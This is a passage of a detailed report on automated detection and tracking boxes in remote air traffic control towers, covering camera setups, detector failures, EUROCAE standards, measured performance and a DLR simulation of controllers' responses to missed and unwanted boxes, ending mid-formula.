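# Air traffic controllers and automated detection in remote towers: over-reliance, missed detections and alarm fatigue

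## What does a remote tower controller see, and what does automated detection add?

In a remote tower, air traffic controllers run an airport's traffic by watching camera images instead of looking out of tower windows. The tower may be a few hundred metres from the runway or in another part of the country. Because the images are digital video, software can search them and draw a box around anything it classifies as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or an animal. This can help controllers notice objects they would have overlooked, but the software also misses some objects and marks others that do not matter. Controllers may stop searching the parts of the picture without boxes (over-reliance), or respond late or not at all to warnings because too many earlier ones were needless (alarm fatigue).

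Sweden opened the first remote tower that fully met the international requirements in 2015, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s *Guidance Material on remote aerodrome air traffic services* (2023). Japan had been giving pilots flight information from remote sites since 1974, at first with only a limited picture of the airfield.

### The workplace

A remote tower controller mostly sees a panorama, a row of screens on which software joins the pictures from several fixed cameras. Breaking Travel News' *Fully digital control tower launches at London City* (2021) reports that sixteen cameras on a mast at London City Airport cover 360 degrees, and that controllers at Swanwick, 115 kilometres away, watch the panorama on 14 screens. In *Visualising the sky better at Jersey Airport’s remote air traffic control tower*, Moore (2020), a controller at Jersey, describes a smaller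 system with 11 fixed cameras, a 240-degree view and three screens, which is a back-up in case staff have to leave the ordinary tower.

A picture that wide shows little detail in any one place. For a closer look, controllers steer a pan-tilt-zoom camera, which replaces binoculars. London City's cameras magnify up to 30 times. The airport has two, according to Engadget's *London City is the first major airport to control air traffic*, so controllers can inspect at most two places closely at once.

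The rest of the equipment is much the same as in an ordinary tower: radio for pilots and drivers, lines to neighbouring control units, flight plans, weather readings, controls for the runway lights and a signal lamp in case the radio fails. Some installations also play the sound of the airfield. Radar may not be available. Under the European provisions that EASA cites, controllers should continuously watch flights near the airport, as well as vehicles and people on the runways and taxiways, and should add radar or a similar surveillance system "where available". After a four-year project at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Fürstenau, Ellinger and colleagues (2013) noted in *Remote Airport Traffic Control Center (RaiCe)* that controllers at small airports often get traffic information only from the view, the radio and an approach radar. Controllers told the DLR researchers that, beyond spotting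 and identifying an aircraft, they also use subtle cues in its motion.

Video differs from a window in ways that can affect detection. EASA relays a recommendation that events appear on the screen within one second, in which time an aircraft landing at 120 knots covers about 60 metres. Some cameras brighten dusk so much that controllers may misjudge when darkness has fallen. Screen size also matters. In Jersey, fifteen controllers wore eye trackers while they searched for targets on two sets of screens. Contrary to what staff there expected, the controllers found targets faster on the 43-inch screens, although they preferred the larger ones. Moore gives no figures for the difference, so it may be small. The mismatch is still relevant to detection aids, because much of the evidence on them consists of what controllers say they like.

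Software can add two kinds of mark to this picture. One is a label that follows an aircraft's radar return or transponder signal and shows details such as its call sign and altitude. This is known in the industry as "radar tracking", and it works mainly for aircraft and vehicles that transmit. The other is a box that the software places by analysing the video alone ("visual tracking"), so it can also mark a deer, a pedestrian or an aircraft with no transponder. According to EASA, one aim of such aids is to let controllers spend more time scanning the airfield, but controllers who relied on them too much would scan it less.

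### One landing

EASA suggests testing a camera system with a scenario in which the controller detects an aircraft of a given size five nautical miles from the runway, recognises it in time to clear it to land, and follows it until it reaches the apron, where aircraft park. A light aircraft arriving at a small airport with one runway would cover the five miles in two and a half minutes at 120 knots.

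Controllers can find an expected aircraft fairly easily because they know where to look from the flight plan and the pilot's radio call. An unexpected aircraft is much harder to find. For example, if a pilot has selected the wrong frequency and left the transponder off, the controller hears no call and sees no label. Without a radar that can detect aircraft without a transponder signal, only the controller's eyes or a video-based detector will find it.

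Before clearing an aircraft to land, the controller has to check that the runway is free of vehicles, people, animals and debris by looking along its whole length, perhaps with the zoom camera. Small, motionless things are the easiest to miss, such as a hare at the edge of the grass or a tool that a maintenance crew has left behind. A joint between two camera pictures can also break up the view at an important spot, so EASA asks designers to keep joints away from runway entrances and the positions where aircraft wait.

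As the aircraft approaches, the controller may zoom in to check whether the landing gear is down or smoke is coming from an engine. If something is wrong, the controller must tell the pilot immediately. During the seconds when the zoom camera points at the aircraft, a van driving onto the far end of the runway appears only in the panorama, where it is small.

After touchdown, the controller watches the aircraft slow down, turn off the runway and taxi away, and must see that its tail is clear before letting anyone else use the runway. The risk is that the controller looks to the next arrival too soon and misses that the first aircraft has stopped before clearing the runway.

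A box around an arriving aircraft adds little, since the controller is already looking at it. A box could add a good deal during the runway check, when the controller wants to know whether anything is on the runway. But a runway without boxes seems clear whether it is empty or the detector has missed a hare.

### In service, on trial and on offer

A remote tower doesn't have to have automated detection. EASA lists visual tracking among possible aids, and the industry standard for remote tower cameras, EUROCAE's *Minimum Aviation System Performance Standard for Remote Tower Optical Systems* (2018), also known as ED-240A, treats it as optional. The number of remote towers is therefore a poor estimate of how many controllers use automated detection.

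Remote towers themselves are well established. Avinor, which runs Norway's airports, was operating 14 towers from a centre in Bodø and aimed for 21 by 2027, according to CAPA's *Avinor launches trial of multiple operations at remote tower centre in Bodo* (2026). Sweden and Italy also each serve several airports remotely, according to CAPA's *ATC* (2025). In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has put digital towers into service at Bartow in Florida and Kenai in Alaska, and five more airports are to follow, according to dpa-AFX's *FAA Deploys First Digital Air Traffic Control Towers In Florida And Alaska* (2026). An earlier remote tower at Leesburg, Virginia, operated from 2018 until June 2023. AVweb's *Digital Towers Operational at Two Airports* reports that the FAA ended that programme after the manufacturer, Saab, withdrew from the approval process. The first design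 approval under the new programme went to another manufacturer, Frequentis, and initially covers only single-runway airports in Class D airspace, the category around smaller airports with a control tower.

There is less public evidence about automatic marking in daily service. London City's system can show call signs, altitudes and speeds and can track moving objects, according to Breaking Travel News. At Jersey, the zoom cameras can follow an aircraft by its label, according to Moore. Both accounts are five or six years old and describe what the equipment can do, not how often controllers leave these functions on. EASA strongly recommends that controllers be able to switch every overlay off. According to AVweb, American digital towers can include identification tags on aircraft, but neither AVweb nor dpa-AFX reports boxes around other moving objects at Bartow or Kenai. CAPA also reports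 no automatic marking at Bodø, where the current trial, begun on 12 February 2026, concerns the control of airports in pairs.

Other functions are offered or being tested. In ATC Network's *The Human Factor in Remote Tower Operations*, NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, described optional extras such as software that marks flocks of birds and cameras that automatically scan the runway before an approach. The article left open whether controllers would see every relevant detail on a screen in time, and how their scanning would change when several screens show the same scene at different magnifications. According to EASA, trials in SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, found visual tracking useful for noticing birds.

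*Presenting ADS-B Labels in a Conventional and in a Remote Virtual Tower* (Jakobi, Schön and colleagues, 2026) reports a German trial of labels rather than boxes. Five controllers and five flight information officers watched recorded traffic at Braunschweig-Wolfsburg Airport through a virtual reality headset. Labels appeared only on aircraft that broadcast their own position by radio (ADS-B), which small aircraft need not do. The researchers asked whether participants would want the labels even though unequipped aircraft would have none and "might be overlooked". Nine agreed strongly and the tenth agreed. In their comments, participants also worried that missing labels could give a false picture of the traffic. Nobody in the trial controlled the traffic, and the researchers collected opinions instead of counting overlooked aircraft. The trial is good evidence that these users would accept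 incomplete labelling, but it doesn't show how many aircraft they would miss as a result.

### What controllers see unaided

Judging a detector requires knowing what controllers see without one. *Tower Controllers’ Visual Detection of a Small Unmanned Aircraft System* (Lennertz, Sparko and colleagues, 2019), a study carried out for the FAA at the Volpe transportation research centre, tested this in ordinary air traffic control, with direct sight of the airfield and no cameras. Tower controllers guided an aircraft around the circuit of a small airfield eight times. One drone hovered nearby on six rounds, two on another, and none on the remaining round. Across all controllers and rounds, the controllers spotted 19 of a possible 72 drones, or 26%. When two drones were present, nobody saw both.

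Controllers who saw the drone often misjudged its position. It hovered at 175 or 300 feet, and their altitude estimates were on average 632 feet too high. In 15 of the 19 cases they also gave the pilot a wrong position, most often placing the drone on the wrong side of the aircraft, or ahead of the aircraft when it was behind or beside it. They were still generally confident that they had seen all the traffic and described it accurately.

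Drones are hard to spot. The model in the experiment, a DJI Phantom 4 Pro, is about 35 centimetres across. At one kilometre it spans roughly 1.2 minutes of arc, close to the finest detail that normal eyesight can resolve. A hovering drone also has no movement to catch the eye, and its operator will not usually be talking to the tower. Contrast matters too. Lennertz and colleagues quote a pilot who noticed a white drone against a dark blue-green background and was sure he would have missed it over land. The 26% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well controllers see a fire engine on a taxiway, which is a far easier target. However, these controllers were expecting drones and had little else to do, and a busy controller with no warning might have seen fewer.

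### Four possible outcomes

A detector may or may not draw a box around an object in the picture, and that object may or may not matter to the controller. EUROCAE calls drawing these boxes "box-and-follow" and names the combinations as follows.

| | Box on the screen | No box on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Object of interest** | Hit ("wanted box-and-follow") | Miss ("missed box-and-follow") |
| **Object of no interest** | False detection ("unwanted box-and-follow") | Correct rejection |

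The hit rate is the share of the top row that falls in the left-hand cell. If 100 objects of interest cross the picture and the detector marks 92, the hit rate is 92%. False alarms, such as boxes drawn around swaying bushes, don't affect it.

In EUROCAE's definitions, whether an object is "of interest" depends only on whether the controller considers it so. Both classes include aircraft, vehicles, people, animals and obstacles, moving or temporarily stationary, on the ground or in the air. A car on the public road behind the fence and an identical car on the taxiway therefore fall in different rows of the table, and a box around the first is a false detection even though the detector has found a real car. This makes it hard to compare hit rates and false detection counts between airports without knowing what each airport decided to count. EUROCAE also says that a success rate close to 100%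 is possible only with specially marked objects in a carefully controlled setting. On a real airfield, missed and false detections will both occur, and their frequency depends on the method and the conditions.

### A box is not an alert

A box marks a detected object, while an alert signals a situation that needs the controller's attention, such as a vehicle on a runway where an aircraft is about to land. This difference greatly affects how often each is correct.

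Aircraft and vehicles move about an airport all day, so most boxes surround real traffic. Suppose a detector draws 300 boxes in a shift and 15 are mistakes. A controller who looks at any box will then find something relevant 95% of the time.

Alerts concern rare events. Suppose that in 10,000 landings a vehicle strays onto the runway once, that the alert function catches it, and that the function also sounds by mistake in one landing out of every thousand. That makes about ten false alerts for one true one, so the share of true alerts is about 9%. The function has behaved correctly in 99.9% of the landings and is still wrong ten times out of eleven when it sounds, because the base rate of the event is so low. (These numbers are illustrations and do not come from any airport.)

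A mistaken box clutters the screen and may cover something important, while a mistaken alert interrupts the controller, and if the controller believes it, a pilot may have to break off a landing. If the alert function gets its positions from the detector, it cannot warn about a vehicle that the detector missed.

Some marks fall between boxes and alerts. A box around a flock of birds near the runway appears rarely and usually calls for action, so in practice it works more like an alert. The same is true of marks that highlight small debris. Controllers may therefore come to trust the boxes on aircraft and disregard those on birds, though both come from the same system.

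### Reliance, compliance and their failures

Reliance means assuming that nothing is there when the detector shows no box or alert. A controller who sees no box on the runway, glances at both ends and clears an aircraft to land is relying on the detector for the stretch in between. Compliance means acting on a box or alert when it appears. For example, a box appears beside a taxiway at dusk, and the controller turns the zoom camera towards it, finds a fox and holds the next departure. Neither is a fault in itself, because a detector that nobody relied on or complied with would be useless.

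Over-reliance means checking the scene less than the detector's real hit rate warrants. A controller might stop watching the far third of the runway because boxes have always appeared there when needed, and then miss a worker standing still beside a broken light, whom the detector has not marked. The harm depends on how well the controller would have done alone. Suppose that the detector marks 90% of vehicles and that a controller who keeps scanning would see 95% of them unaided. If the two err independently, only 0.5% of vehicles escape both. If the controller stops scanning, 10% escape, twenty times as many. For small drones, if the controller would see only 26% unaided, as in the Volpe study, the same lapse raises the share that escape only from 7.4% to 10%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since haze that hides a vehicle from the controller on the screen is likely to hide it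 from the software too, and continued scanning then catches less. A single missed object does not prove over-reliance, because even a controller who scans exactly as much as the hit rate warrants will sometimes miss what the detector misses.

Alarm fatigue means responding to alerts more slowly, or not at all, after many earlier ones were false or needed no action. For example, an alert might sound a dozen times in a morning for a tractor mowing at a safe distance from the runway. When it sounds that afternoon for a van that has entered the runway, the controller finishes a radio call before looking up. A controller who is annoyed by the tractor alerts but still checks each one immediately does not have alarm fatigue in this sense.

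## How do the detectors work, and when do they miss or mismark something?

To put a box around an object, software has to find a patch of pixels that might be an object, classify it, match it to the same object in earlier frames, and draw the box in the right place. Some systems also locate the object on the airport map. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from researchers who ran their own software on video of real airports, not from remote towers in daily service.

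### Finding an object

Distance is the first limit on what a detector can find. EUROCAE's ED-240A describes a DLR research system at Braunschweig-Wolfsburg in whose panorama each pixel covers about 0.3 metres at 500 metres. At 1,500 metres each pixel covers 0.9 metres, so a standing adult is two pixels tall and less than one pixel wide. People watching that panorama could detect a person out to 500 metres and a pickup truck out to 1,500. Software also needs some minimum number of pixels, so it may not draw a box around a worker at the far end of a long runway. Sharper cameras extend the detection range but don't remove the limit.

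The simpler way to find objects is to look for motion. The software subtracts each frame from the next, or from a stored picture of the empty scene, and picks out places where the brightness has changed by more than a set amount. This method needs no training and responds to anything that moves, including things nobody anticipated. It also responds to waves, swaying bushes and cloud shadows, so the controller sees boxes flickering over water or grass. A low-contrast object, such as a grey van on wet concrete, may change the picture so little that it gets no box.

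Motion detection also fails on real objects that don't shift across the picture. A tool lying on the runway never triggers it. An aircraft flying straight towards the camera may not trigger it either, because its image grows slowly without moving sideways. An aircraft on a long final approach, filmed from beside the runway, flies almost straight towards the camera. Under ED-240A, a box should appear soon after an object starts moving, with an exception for objects moving straight towards the camera.

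Some detectors use a neural network trained on labelled pictures. The network searches a frame for shapes like those in its training set and gives each find a rectangle, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It can find a parked van and ignore a moving bush, but it can miss objects that differ from its examples. Lighthouse Avionics, an Ohio company, tested a camera system that used such networks at Griffiss International Airport in New York State, with FAA funding. In *Low-Altitude Low-Cost Networkable Virtual Control Tower with Localized Sensor Systems*, Bair, Adelmann and colleagues report that the networks detected fewer aircraft at longer distances, as expected, but also did badly within one kilometre. They suspect that the training pictures contained too few aircraft below the horizon, particularly aircraft approaching a runway.

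Searching a whole panorama with a network also takes a lot of computing. Barrowclough, Briseid and colleagues (2019), in *Real-time processing of high resolution video and 3D model-based tracking*, used video from 14 cameras at the remote tower of Sundsvall-Timrå in Sweden. Their network, from the YOLO ("you only look once") family, finds and classifies objects in a single pass. It could process only a small piece of the picture at a time, and a full scan took a couple of seconds. They therefore scanned everything once at start-up, then checked only where the picture had changed or where the system predicted a tracked object would be. As with motion detection, a stationary vehicle can go unnoticed, because if the first scan misses it, nothing prompts another check until it moves. Graphics processors are much faster now than in 2019, so a current system might not need this shortcut.

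Rain, haze and glare reduce contrast for both methods. Glare is difficult because each camera sets its own exposure, and a camera facing the sun needs a very different setting from one facing away. A dark vehicle on glaring tarmac may lose its outline, and the detector then draws no box where the controller can see least.

### Classifying it

Barrowclough and colleagues used three classes (aircraft, vehicle and person) and discarded any detection with a confidence below 0.65. Four controllers who commented on an early version thought these classes were enough, but mentioned adding one for birds and drones. Without that class, the detector either misses a gull near the runway or mislabels it. But adding classes doesn't guarantee a better result, as the networks at Griffiss had trouble telling crewed aircraft, drones and birds apart.

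Networks often output several boxes for one object, so the software has to remove duplicates. The Sundsvall system kept the box with the highest confidence and deleted others of the same class that overlapped it heavily. The boxes for two aircraft can overlap just as heavily when one is partly behind the other, so the controller may see a single box around both.

ED-240A lets airports define areas where the software starts no boxes, to keep boxes off objects that are correctly classified but irrelevant, such as cars on a road outside the fence. It also says controllers should be able to mask further areas temporarily, with a clear sign on the screen that the mask is active. Because a mask covers part of the picture rather than the ground, an aircraft passing low in front of the masked road may lose its box, and a van that enters the airfield from that road may get its first box only after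 it leaves the masked area.

### Following it from frame to frame

A detection shows that there is an aircraft in one frame. To follow it, the software has to decide which detection in the next frame is the same aircraft. In *Airside Surveillance by Computer Vision in Low-Visibility and Low-Fidelity Environment*, Thai, Alam and Lilith (2023) paired old and new detections so that the total distance between them was as small as possible, and rejected pairs that were too far apart. They then used a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts an object's next position from its earlier positions, speed and acceleration, and corrects the prediction whenever a new detection arrives. When a detection is missing, the prediction takes its place.

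The box marking an aircraft can keep moving smoothly while the aircraft passes behind a hangar, but during that time it shows where the aircraft is expected to be. If the aircraft has stopped behind the hangar, the box may come out the other side without it.

Thai and colleagues traced one failure in detail, on video of Houston's main airport in simulated rain and fog. An aircraft on the runway disappeared behind another one, and the tracking filter kept predicting its position. Lens distortion made the straight runway look curved, so the prediction drifted downwards, away from the real aircraft. The aircraft in front appeared across two camera images of different brightness, and the detector registered it as two aircraft. The software assigned one half of it to the hidden aircraft's track. When the hidden aircraft came back into view, it was too far from its predicted position, so the software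 gave it a new track as if it had just arrived. On a controller's screen, a box would have sat on the wrong aircraft for a while, and any call sign on that box would have been wrong too.

Swapped tracks are also a known problem for zoom cameras that follow an object automatically. EUROCAE warned in 2018 that such a camera might switch to another object that passes close by with a similar motion. *Improving the Accuracy of Automatic Object Tracking by Using Posture Recognition* (Inoue, Brown and Yamada, 2026) describes work on the same problem at Japan's Electronic Navigation Research Institute, using a newer version of YOLO and video from Sendai Airport. YOLO recognises that an object is an aircraft but not that it is the same aircraft as before. In the paper's example, two aircraft crossed slowly in the picture for about 12 seconds. Near the end, detection of the aircraft the camera was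 following became unstable for roughly a second, and the camera switched to the other.

The researchers first tried to tell aircraft apart by their motion. This worked poorly at low speeds because the edges of the rectangles drawn around the aircraft jitter from frame to frame, which hides the real movement. They then trained the network to recognise the nose, fuselage, wings, tail and fin so that the software could work out which way an aircraft was facing, and they tracked the tip of the fin instead of the middle of the rectangle. In preliminary tests, tracking was steadier when aircraft crossed paths. The paper doesn't report how often the software mixed up aircraft before or after the change, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The researchers expect trouble when several aircraft face the same way, as in a taxiway queue. They labelled only daytime images.

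Under ED-240A, the box around an object disappears once the object has stopped moving for a set number of seconds, which can differ between areas of the airport, and it should return when the object moves again. This keeps boxes off parked aircraft, but a van that breaks down on the runway can also lose its box while it is still in the way, unless the airport has set a long time for the runway.

### Placing it on the map and drawing the box

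A single camera gives a direction but no distance. Barrowclough and colleagues lined up each camera with a terrain model of the airport, so that every pixel showing the ground had a known position. The terrain model recorded heights in steps of one metre. Because cameras see a distant runway at a very shallow angle, a small error in height causes a large error in position. With a camera 20 metres above flat ground, an error of half a metre in terrain height shifts a point 1,500 metres away by nearly 40 metres. This hardly affects a box on the video, but an alert that depends on whether a van has crossed the line before the runway could easily be wrong.

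The method is only for objects on the ground. For an aircraft in the air, the stored distance is that of the terrain behind it, if there is any, so the map would show the aircraft too far away. Lighthouse Avionics instead combined bearings from three camera units to locate aircraft. When people marked the aircraft in the video by hand, the average horizontal error was 6.5 metres within 1.5 kilometres and 17 metres at 1.5 to 3 kilometres. These averages exclude cases where the aircraft and the units were nearly in line, which produced the largest errors.

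Drawing the box adds a few faults that the controller can see. If the tracking takes longer than the video processing, the box trails behind its object. In EUROCAE's example, a lag of two frames at 30 frames per second puts the box about four metres behind an aircraft moving at 120 knots. At night, a departing aircraft's lights may be all that stands out. The software then treats them as a cluster of small objects and draws a box that is off-centre or encloses only part of the aircraft. Unsteady boxes distracted the controllers who tried the early Sundsvall system, but in a later version the boxes wobbled only slightly.

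### Adding radar and transponder data

Radar and transponder data can fill several of these gaps, because rain on a lens or a hangar in the line of sight doesn't affect them in the same way. They also identify the aircraft, which video rarely can. In the system at Sendai, the controller picks an aircraft or vehicle from the airport surveillance system's list, and the system points the camera at the target's surveillance position. Image recognition then keeps the target in the centre. If an obstacle hides the target, the software can go back to using the surveillance position.

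This helps least with the objects controllers are least likely to expect, since a vehicle that isn't on the surveillance list can't be picked from it. When EUROCAE (2023) announced the consultation on a later edition of its standard, it named the sensors it had in mind: primary and secondary radar, surface movement radar, multilateration (which locates a transmitter by comparing when its signal reaches several receivers) and ADS-B. Of these, only primary and surface movement radar detect objects that carry no transmitter, so at an airport with neither, drawing a box around a deer still depends on video alone.

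### Measured performance

Thai and colleagues, supported by the manufacturer Saab, report the most detailed figures. They took one frame per second from an hour of video recorded by six cameras in Houston and kept the 3,725 images that contained moving aircraft. They trained a network on the first half of the hour and tested it on the second. To simulate bad weather, they darkened the images and added rain and fog at three levels of severity. They also degraded images to imitate transmission faults. The network had trained only on clear images. The table shows results at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

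| Test images | Hit rate | Boxes that held an aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98.2% | 87.0% |
| Moderate rain and fog | 60.7% | 80.4% |
| The same, after automatic image enhancement | 81.2% | 91.3% |
| Heavy rain and fog | 23.5% | 69.5% |
| The same, after automatic image enhancement | 59.4% | 84.5% |
| Heavy blur | 40.9% | 15.4% |

Heavy rain and fog reduced the hit rate by three quarters, and enhancement recovered about half of the loss. False detections were worse under heavy blur, with more than five wrong boxes for every correct one. A network trained on rainy images might do better, and simulated rain may be easier or harder than real rain.

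In clear conditions, tracking raised the share of boxes that held an aircraft from 87.0% to 98.2%. But the hit rate was 93.3%, lower than for the detector alone at any threshold in the paper. Much of the shortfall came from aircraft that had just appeared and were still small. In the heaviest rain and fog, the hit rate with tracking was 56.8%.

These results are hard to apply to a small airport. Training and test images came from the same cameras within the same hour, which inflates the clear-weather figure. To reduce false detections, the tracking software discarded anything whose diagonal, calculated from wingspan and length, was under 100 feet. A Cessna 172, a common light aircraft, has a diagonal of about 45 feet, so this filter would remove it, along with every car, person and animal. The study also excluded images in which the only aircraft were stationary. Its figures therefore apply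 to moving airliners at a large airport and don't measure how often a detector would miss a vehicle or an animal.

At Griffiss, Lighthouse Avionics adjusted only the detector's confidence threshold to the site and did not train it on the site's video. Bair and colleagues had planned to compare automatic tracks with the positions that aircraft broadcast, but the detector was too unreliable with small or distant objects, changing conditions and aircraft close together, so they had people mark the aircraft by hand. They believe they could have solved the problem with more time, and the task was harder than Houston's because it involved aircraft many kilometres away. Still, the result suggests that an airport shouldn't assume a detector will perform as well on its own video as it did elsewhere.

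### Why a hit rate per frame says little about missed intrusions

A controller doesn't need a box in every frame. If a vehicle drives onto the runway and its box appears two seconds late, the delay may do little harm. The dangerous case is an intruder that gets no box, or gets one too late. The hit rate per frame is not a sound basis for calculating how likely this is.

The 61% hit rate per frame in moderate rain and fog isn't enough to determine how often the detector would miss an entire runway intrusion, because that also depends on whether misses in successive frames are independent. If an aircraft strays onto a runway for ten seconds and the software checks one frame per second, the detector has ten chances to mark it. If the frames are independent, the chance of missing all ten is 0.39^10, or about 1 in 12,000. If the detector instead always marks 61% of aircraft and never marks the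 other 39%, the hit rate per frame is the same, but the chance of missing the whole intrusion is 39%.

A real detector's errors are probably strongly correlated from one frame to the next, though not perfectly. Two successive frames show almost the same picture, with the object at the same size, against the same background and in the same rain. If the software missed the object in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. In Houston, misses clustered when an aircraft first appeared and while another aircraft hid it. Checking 30 frames per second instead of one therefore adds very little. A second camera at a different angle, or a radar, adds more because its errors have different causes.

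The same reasoning applies to false detections. A hundred false boxes in a hundred frames could be a hundred brief flickers around the airfield or one box that stays on a signpost throughout, and controllers would experience these very differently.

Thai and colleagues don't report what share of intrusions got no box within, say, five seconds, which an airport would want to know. Their closest measure is how long a track lasts before its first failure, which was 99.6% of the possible length in clear conditions and 67% in the heaviest rain and fog. This measure only covers aircraft that get a track, so an aircraft that never gets one doesn't lower the score.

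### What the standards specify

ED-240A, the 2018 edition of EUROCAE's standard, leaves most tracking figures to each airport. The organisation providing the service lists which objects need boxes and where. For each entry, it sets how far from the camera the software must be able to start tracking and how often it may then lose the object. In one of the standard's examples, a light aircraft on final approach must have a box from 2,000 metres. The software may lose it for up to three seconds once every 10 seconds, and for three to five seconds once every 30 seconds. At 120 knots, the aircraft covers the 2,000 metres in about 32 seconds. Read literally, the example allows up to 14 of those seconds without a box. EUROCAE stresses that these are sample values, and an airport can set stricter ones.

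The standard's limit on losses applies only once tracking has begun. A detector that never puts a box around an object would fail the distance requirement in a test, but the standard does not specify how often this may happen across many intrusions.

EUROCAE requires the software to calculate each box's position more than once per second (an appendix says at least once). A landing aircraft travels about 60 metres in a second, so a system that barely meets this minimum has to estimate positions between updates to keep the box on the aircraft. EUROCAE allows this smoothing but doesn't count the estimated positions towards the required rate.

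The standard sets no numerical limit on how often unwanted boxes may appear. Under Requirement 17, their frequency "shall be assessed subjectively by the operator", which in this standard means the controller. EUROCAE's reason is that they vary too much in size, location, duration and movement for an objective minimum requirement. In the test, controllers watch a recording of a typical working day and say whether they accept the result. The system settings must be the same as in the test for lost tracks, so a supplier cannot use a sensitive setting to pass one test and a cautious one to pass the other.

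EUROCAE has a point, because ten unwanted boxes over the sea probably matter less than one on the runway. But an airport could count unwanted boxes separately by area and duration, much as the standard already separates short track losses from long ones. A replay of one day also shows only whether controllers find the boxes acceptable at the time, not how they will respond after several months.

All these tests assume clear daylight, with visibility of at least 20 kilometres and at least 10,000 lux of light. EUROCAE chose the easiest conditions on purpose, on the reasonable assumption that a system that fails in them would most probably fail in others too. But a system that passes can still fail in worse conditions. The Houston detector had a hit rate of 98% in clear images but only 24% in heavy rain and fog, which these tests don't cover.

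EUROCAE has since replaced this edition twice. Under *MASPS for Remote Tower Optical Systems* (2021), known as Change 1, the service provider now names the objects and areas of interest, and the supplier works out the camera layout and technical performance. The provider no longer has to state distances from cameras before their positions are decided. For tracking, the provider also describes typical situations to help the supplier tune the system to reduce unwanted boxes. EUROCAE also simplified the technical requirements and added an explanation of what software can and cannot do when it detects motion from video alone.

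The EUROCAE Council approved the current edition, ED-240B, on 31 July 2023, according to remote-tower.eu's *EUROCAE Council approves Remote Tower Standard*. It covers the optional use of radar and other non-optical sensors, and adds a function for recording and playback. EUROCAE's description of the scope calls the boxes "object motion indications", so they still don't seem meant to mark a tool lying on the runway. In its public summaries of the two later editions, EUROCAE gives no numerical limit on unwanted boxes and doesn't say whether requirement 17 survived the simplification. The 2018 figures come from an earlier edition and may no longer apply.

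Lighthouse Avionics aimed for fewer than 0.3 false tracks per hour per square mile, counting false reports of crewed aircraft entering a defined volume of airspace. For missed aircraft, the project aimed only to keep them to a minimum, without giving a number. The false-track target shows that a numerical limit is possible, but it was meant for keeping drones and aircraft apart, not for drawing boxes around vehicles on a runway. It is also less strict than it sounds, because a system just within the limit could produce about 31 false tracks an hour, or one every two minutes, over a circle with a radius of five nautical miles (about 104 square miles).

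The company couldn't test the complete system against this target because automatic tracking still wasn't working when the project ended. To control false detections, it chose a confidence threshold at which none of the sampled images contained more than one false detection. Each unit had 42 fixed cameras and updated about three times a second, producing roughly 450,000 images an hour. Most one-off errors would not last long enough to become tracks, but at that volume, readers can infer very little about the number of false tracks from a limit of one false detection per image.

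## What happened when controllers worked with tracking boxes?

The harm from a missed or unwanted box depends on how the controller uses the picture. The most direct evidence comes from a remote tower simulation that DLR ran in May 2017, which Jakobi and Meixner (2018) describe in *Effects of unwanted tracking boxes in a Remote Tower control environment*. They revised their account for Fürstenau's *Virtual and Remote Control Tower* (2022). According to remote-tower.eu's *What is a reasonable minimum performance of a Visual Tracking Function*, EUROCAE's working group on remote towers, which Jakobi chaired, wanted to know the minimum performance a tracking function needs. Earlier trials had asked controllers whether they liked tracking, but according to Jakobi and Meixner none had varied its quality.

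### The DLR simulation

Seven controllers from several European countries each handled the same simulated traffic at Braunschweig-Wolfsburg Airport four times in one day. They worked alone, with a 200-degree panorama, a zoom camera and no radar. The weather was perfect. The traffic consisted of 17 aircraft movements in about 45 minutes: seven departures, four arrivals, two aircraft flying circuits and four crossing the airport's airspace. All seven controllers already believed in remote towers, and four had worked with visual tracking before, so they were probably more favourable to the technology than the average controller.

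One run had no boxes. In the other three, the software boxed 15 of the 17 movements throughout and never boxed the other two. This hit rate of 88% was above the 85% minimum that controllers in EUROCAE's group had proposed. The 88% is a rate per movement, unlike the Houston rates, which are per frame.

The three runs with boxes differed only in the number of unwanted ones. The researchers first tested these numbers with an eighth controller. They put the runs in random order, changed the call signs, and varied the two aircraft without boxes. The table shows the planned number of unwanted boxes by area and by how long each box stayed on the screen. Each cell gives the numbers for the runs with few, medium and many unwanted boxes.

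| Area | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | 14 / 28 / 42 | 0 / 7 / 14 | 0 / 0 / 7 |
| Taxiway | 14 / 28 / 42 | 7 / 14 / 28 | 0 / 7 / 14 |
| Final approach | 14 / 28 / 42 | 7 / 7 / 14 | 0 / 0 / 7 |
| Traffic pattern | 70 / 140 / 210 | 7 / 7 / 14 | 0 / 0 / 7 |
| All areas | 112 / 224 / 336 | 21 / 35 / 70 | 0 / 7 / 35 |

The totals are 133, 266 and 441. It is unclear whether one controller saw that many boxes in a run or these are sums over all seven controllers. The caption in Fürstenau's book refers to the number of boxes in the 45-minute scenario, which suggests a single run. But every count is a multiple of seven, and dividing by seven gives simple numbers such as 1, 2, 10, 20 and 30, which suggests a sum.

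If the figures are per run, an unwanted box appeared about every 20 seconds in the easiest condition and every six seconds in the hardest. If they are sums, the intervals were about 140 and 43 seconds. The researchers wanted very few unwanted boxes in the first condition and annoyingly many in the last. Neither reading fits both aims well, because one box every 20 seconds is hardly very few, and one every 43 seconds, usually gone after two seconds, is hardly annoyingly many. The published material doesn't show which reading is correct, so anyone who cites the study for how many unwanted boxes controllers will tolerate could be wrong by a factor of seven.

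On either reading, about half of the unwanted boxes were two-second flickers in the traffic pattern. Only the hardest condition had a box that stayed on the runway for 30 seconds, which would give a controller real reason to hold a landing, and this may have happened only once per run.

### Two intruders

Every run also contained two intruders. A maintenance vehicle with permission to drive only as far as the runway holding point crossed the runway during a take-off. An aircraft flew through the airport's airspace from north to south without a clearance or a radio call, and took up only a few pixels on the panorama. An experimenter recorded whether the controller noticed each intruder and how he responded.

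Without boxes, none of the seven controllers noticed the overflight, and four noticed the vehicle. In each of the three conditions with boxes, four noticed the overflight and all seven noticed the vehicle. Controllers who saw the aircraft tried to call it and warned other pilots nearby.

Jakobi and Meixner tested the overflight result with a Friedman test, which compares results from the same people under several conditions. They report a chi-square of 12.0 and a p-value of 0.007. The calculations that follow are a reanalysis of their published counts, not their own work.

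For yes-or-no results, the Friedman test is the same as Cochran's Q:

Q = (k − 1) × (k ΣG² − (ΣG)²) / (k ΣL − ΣL²)

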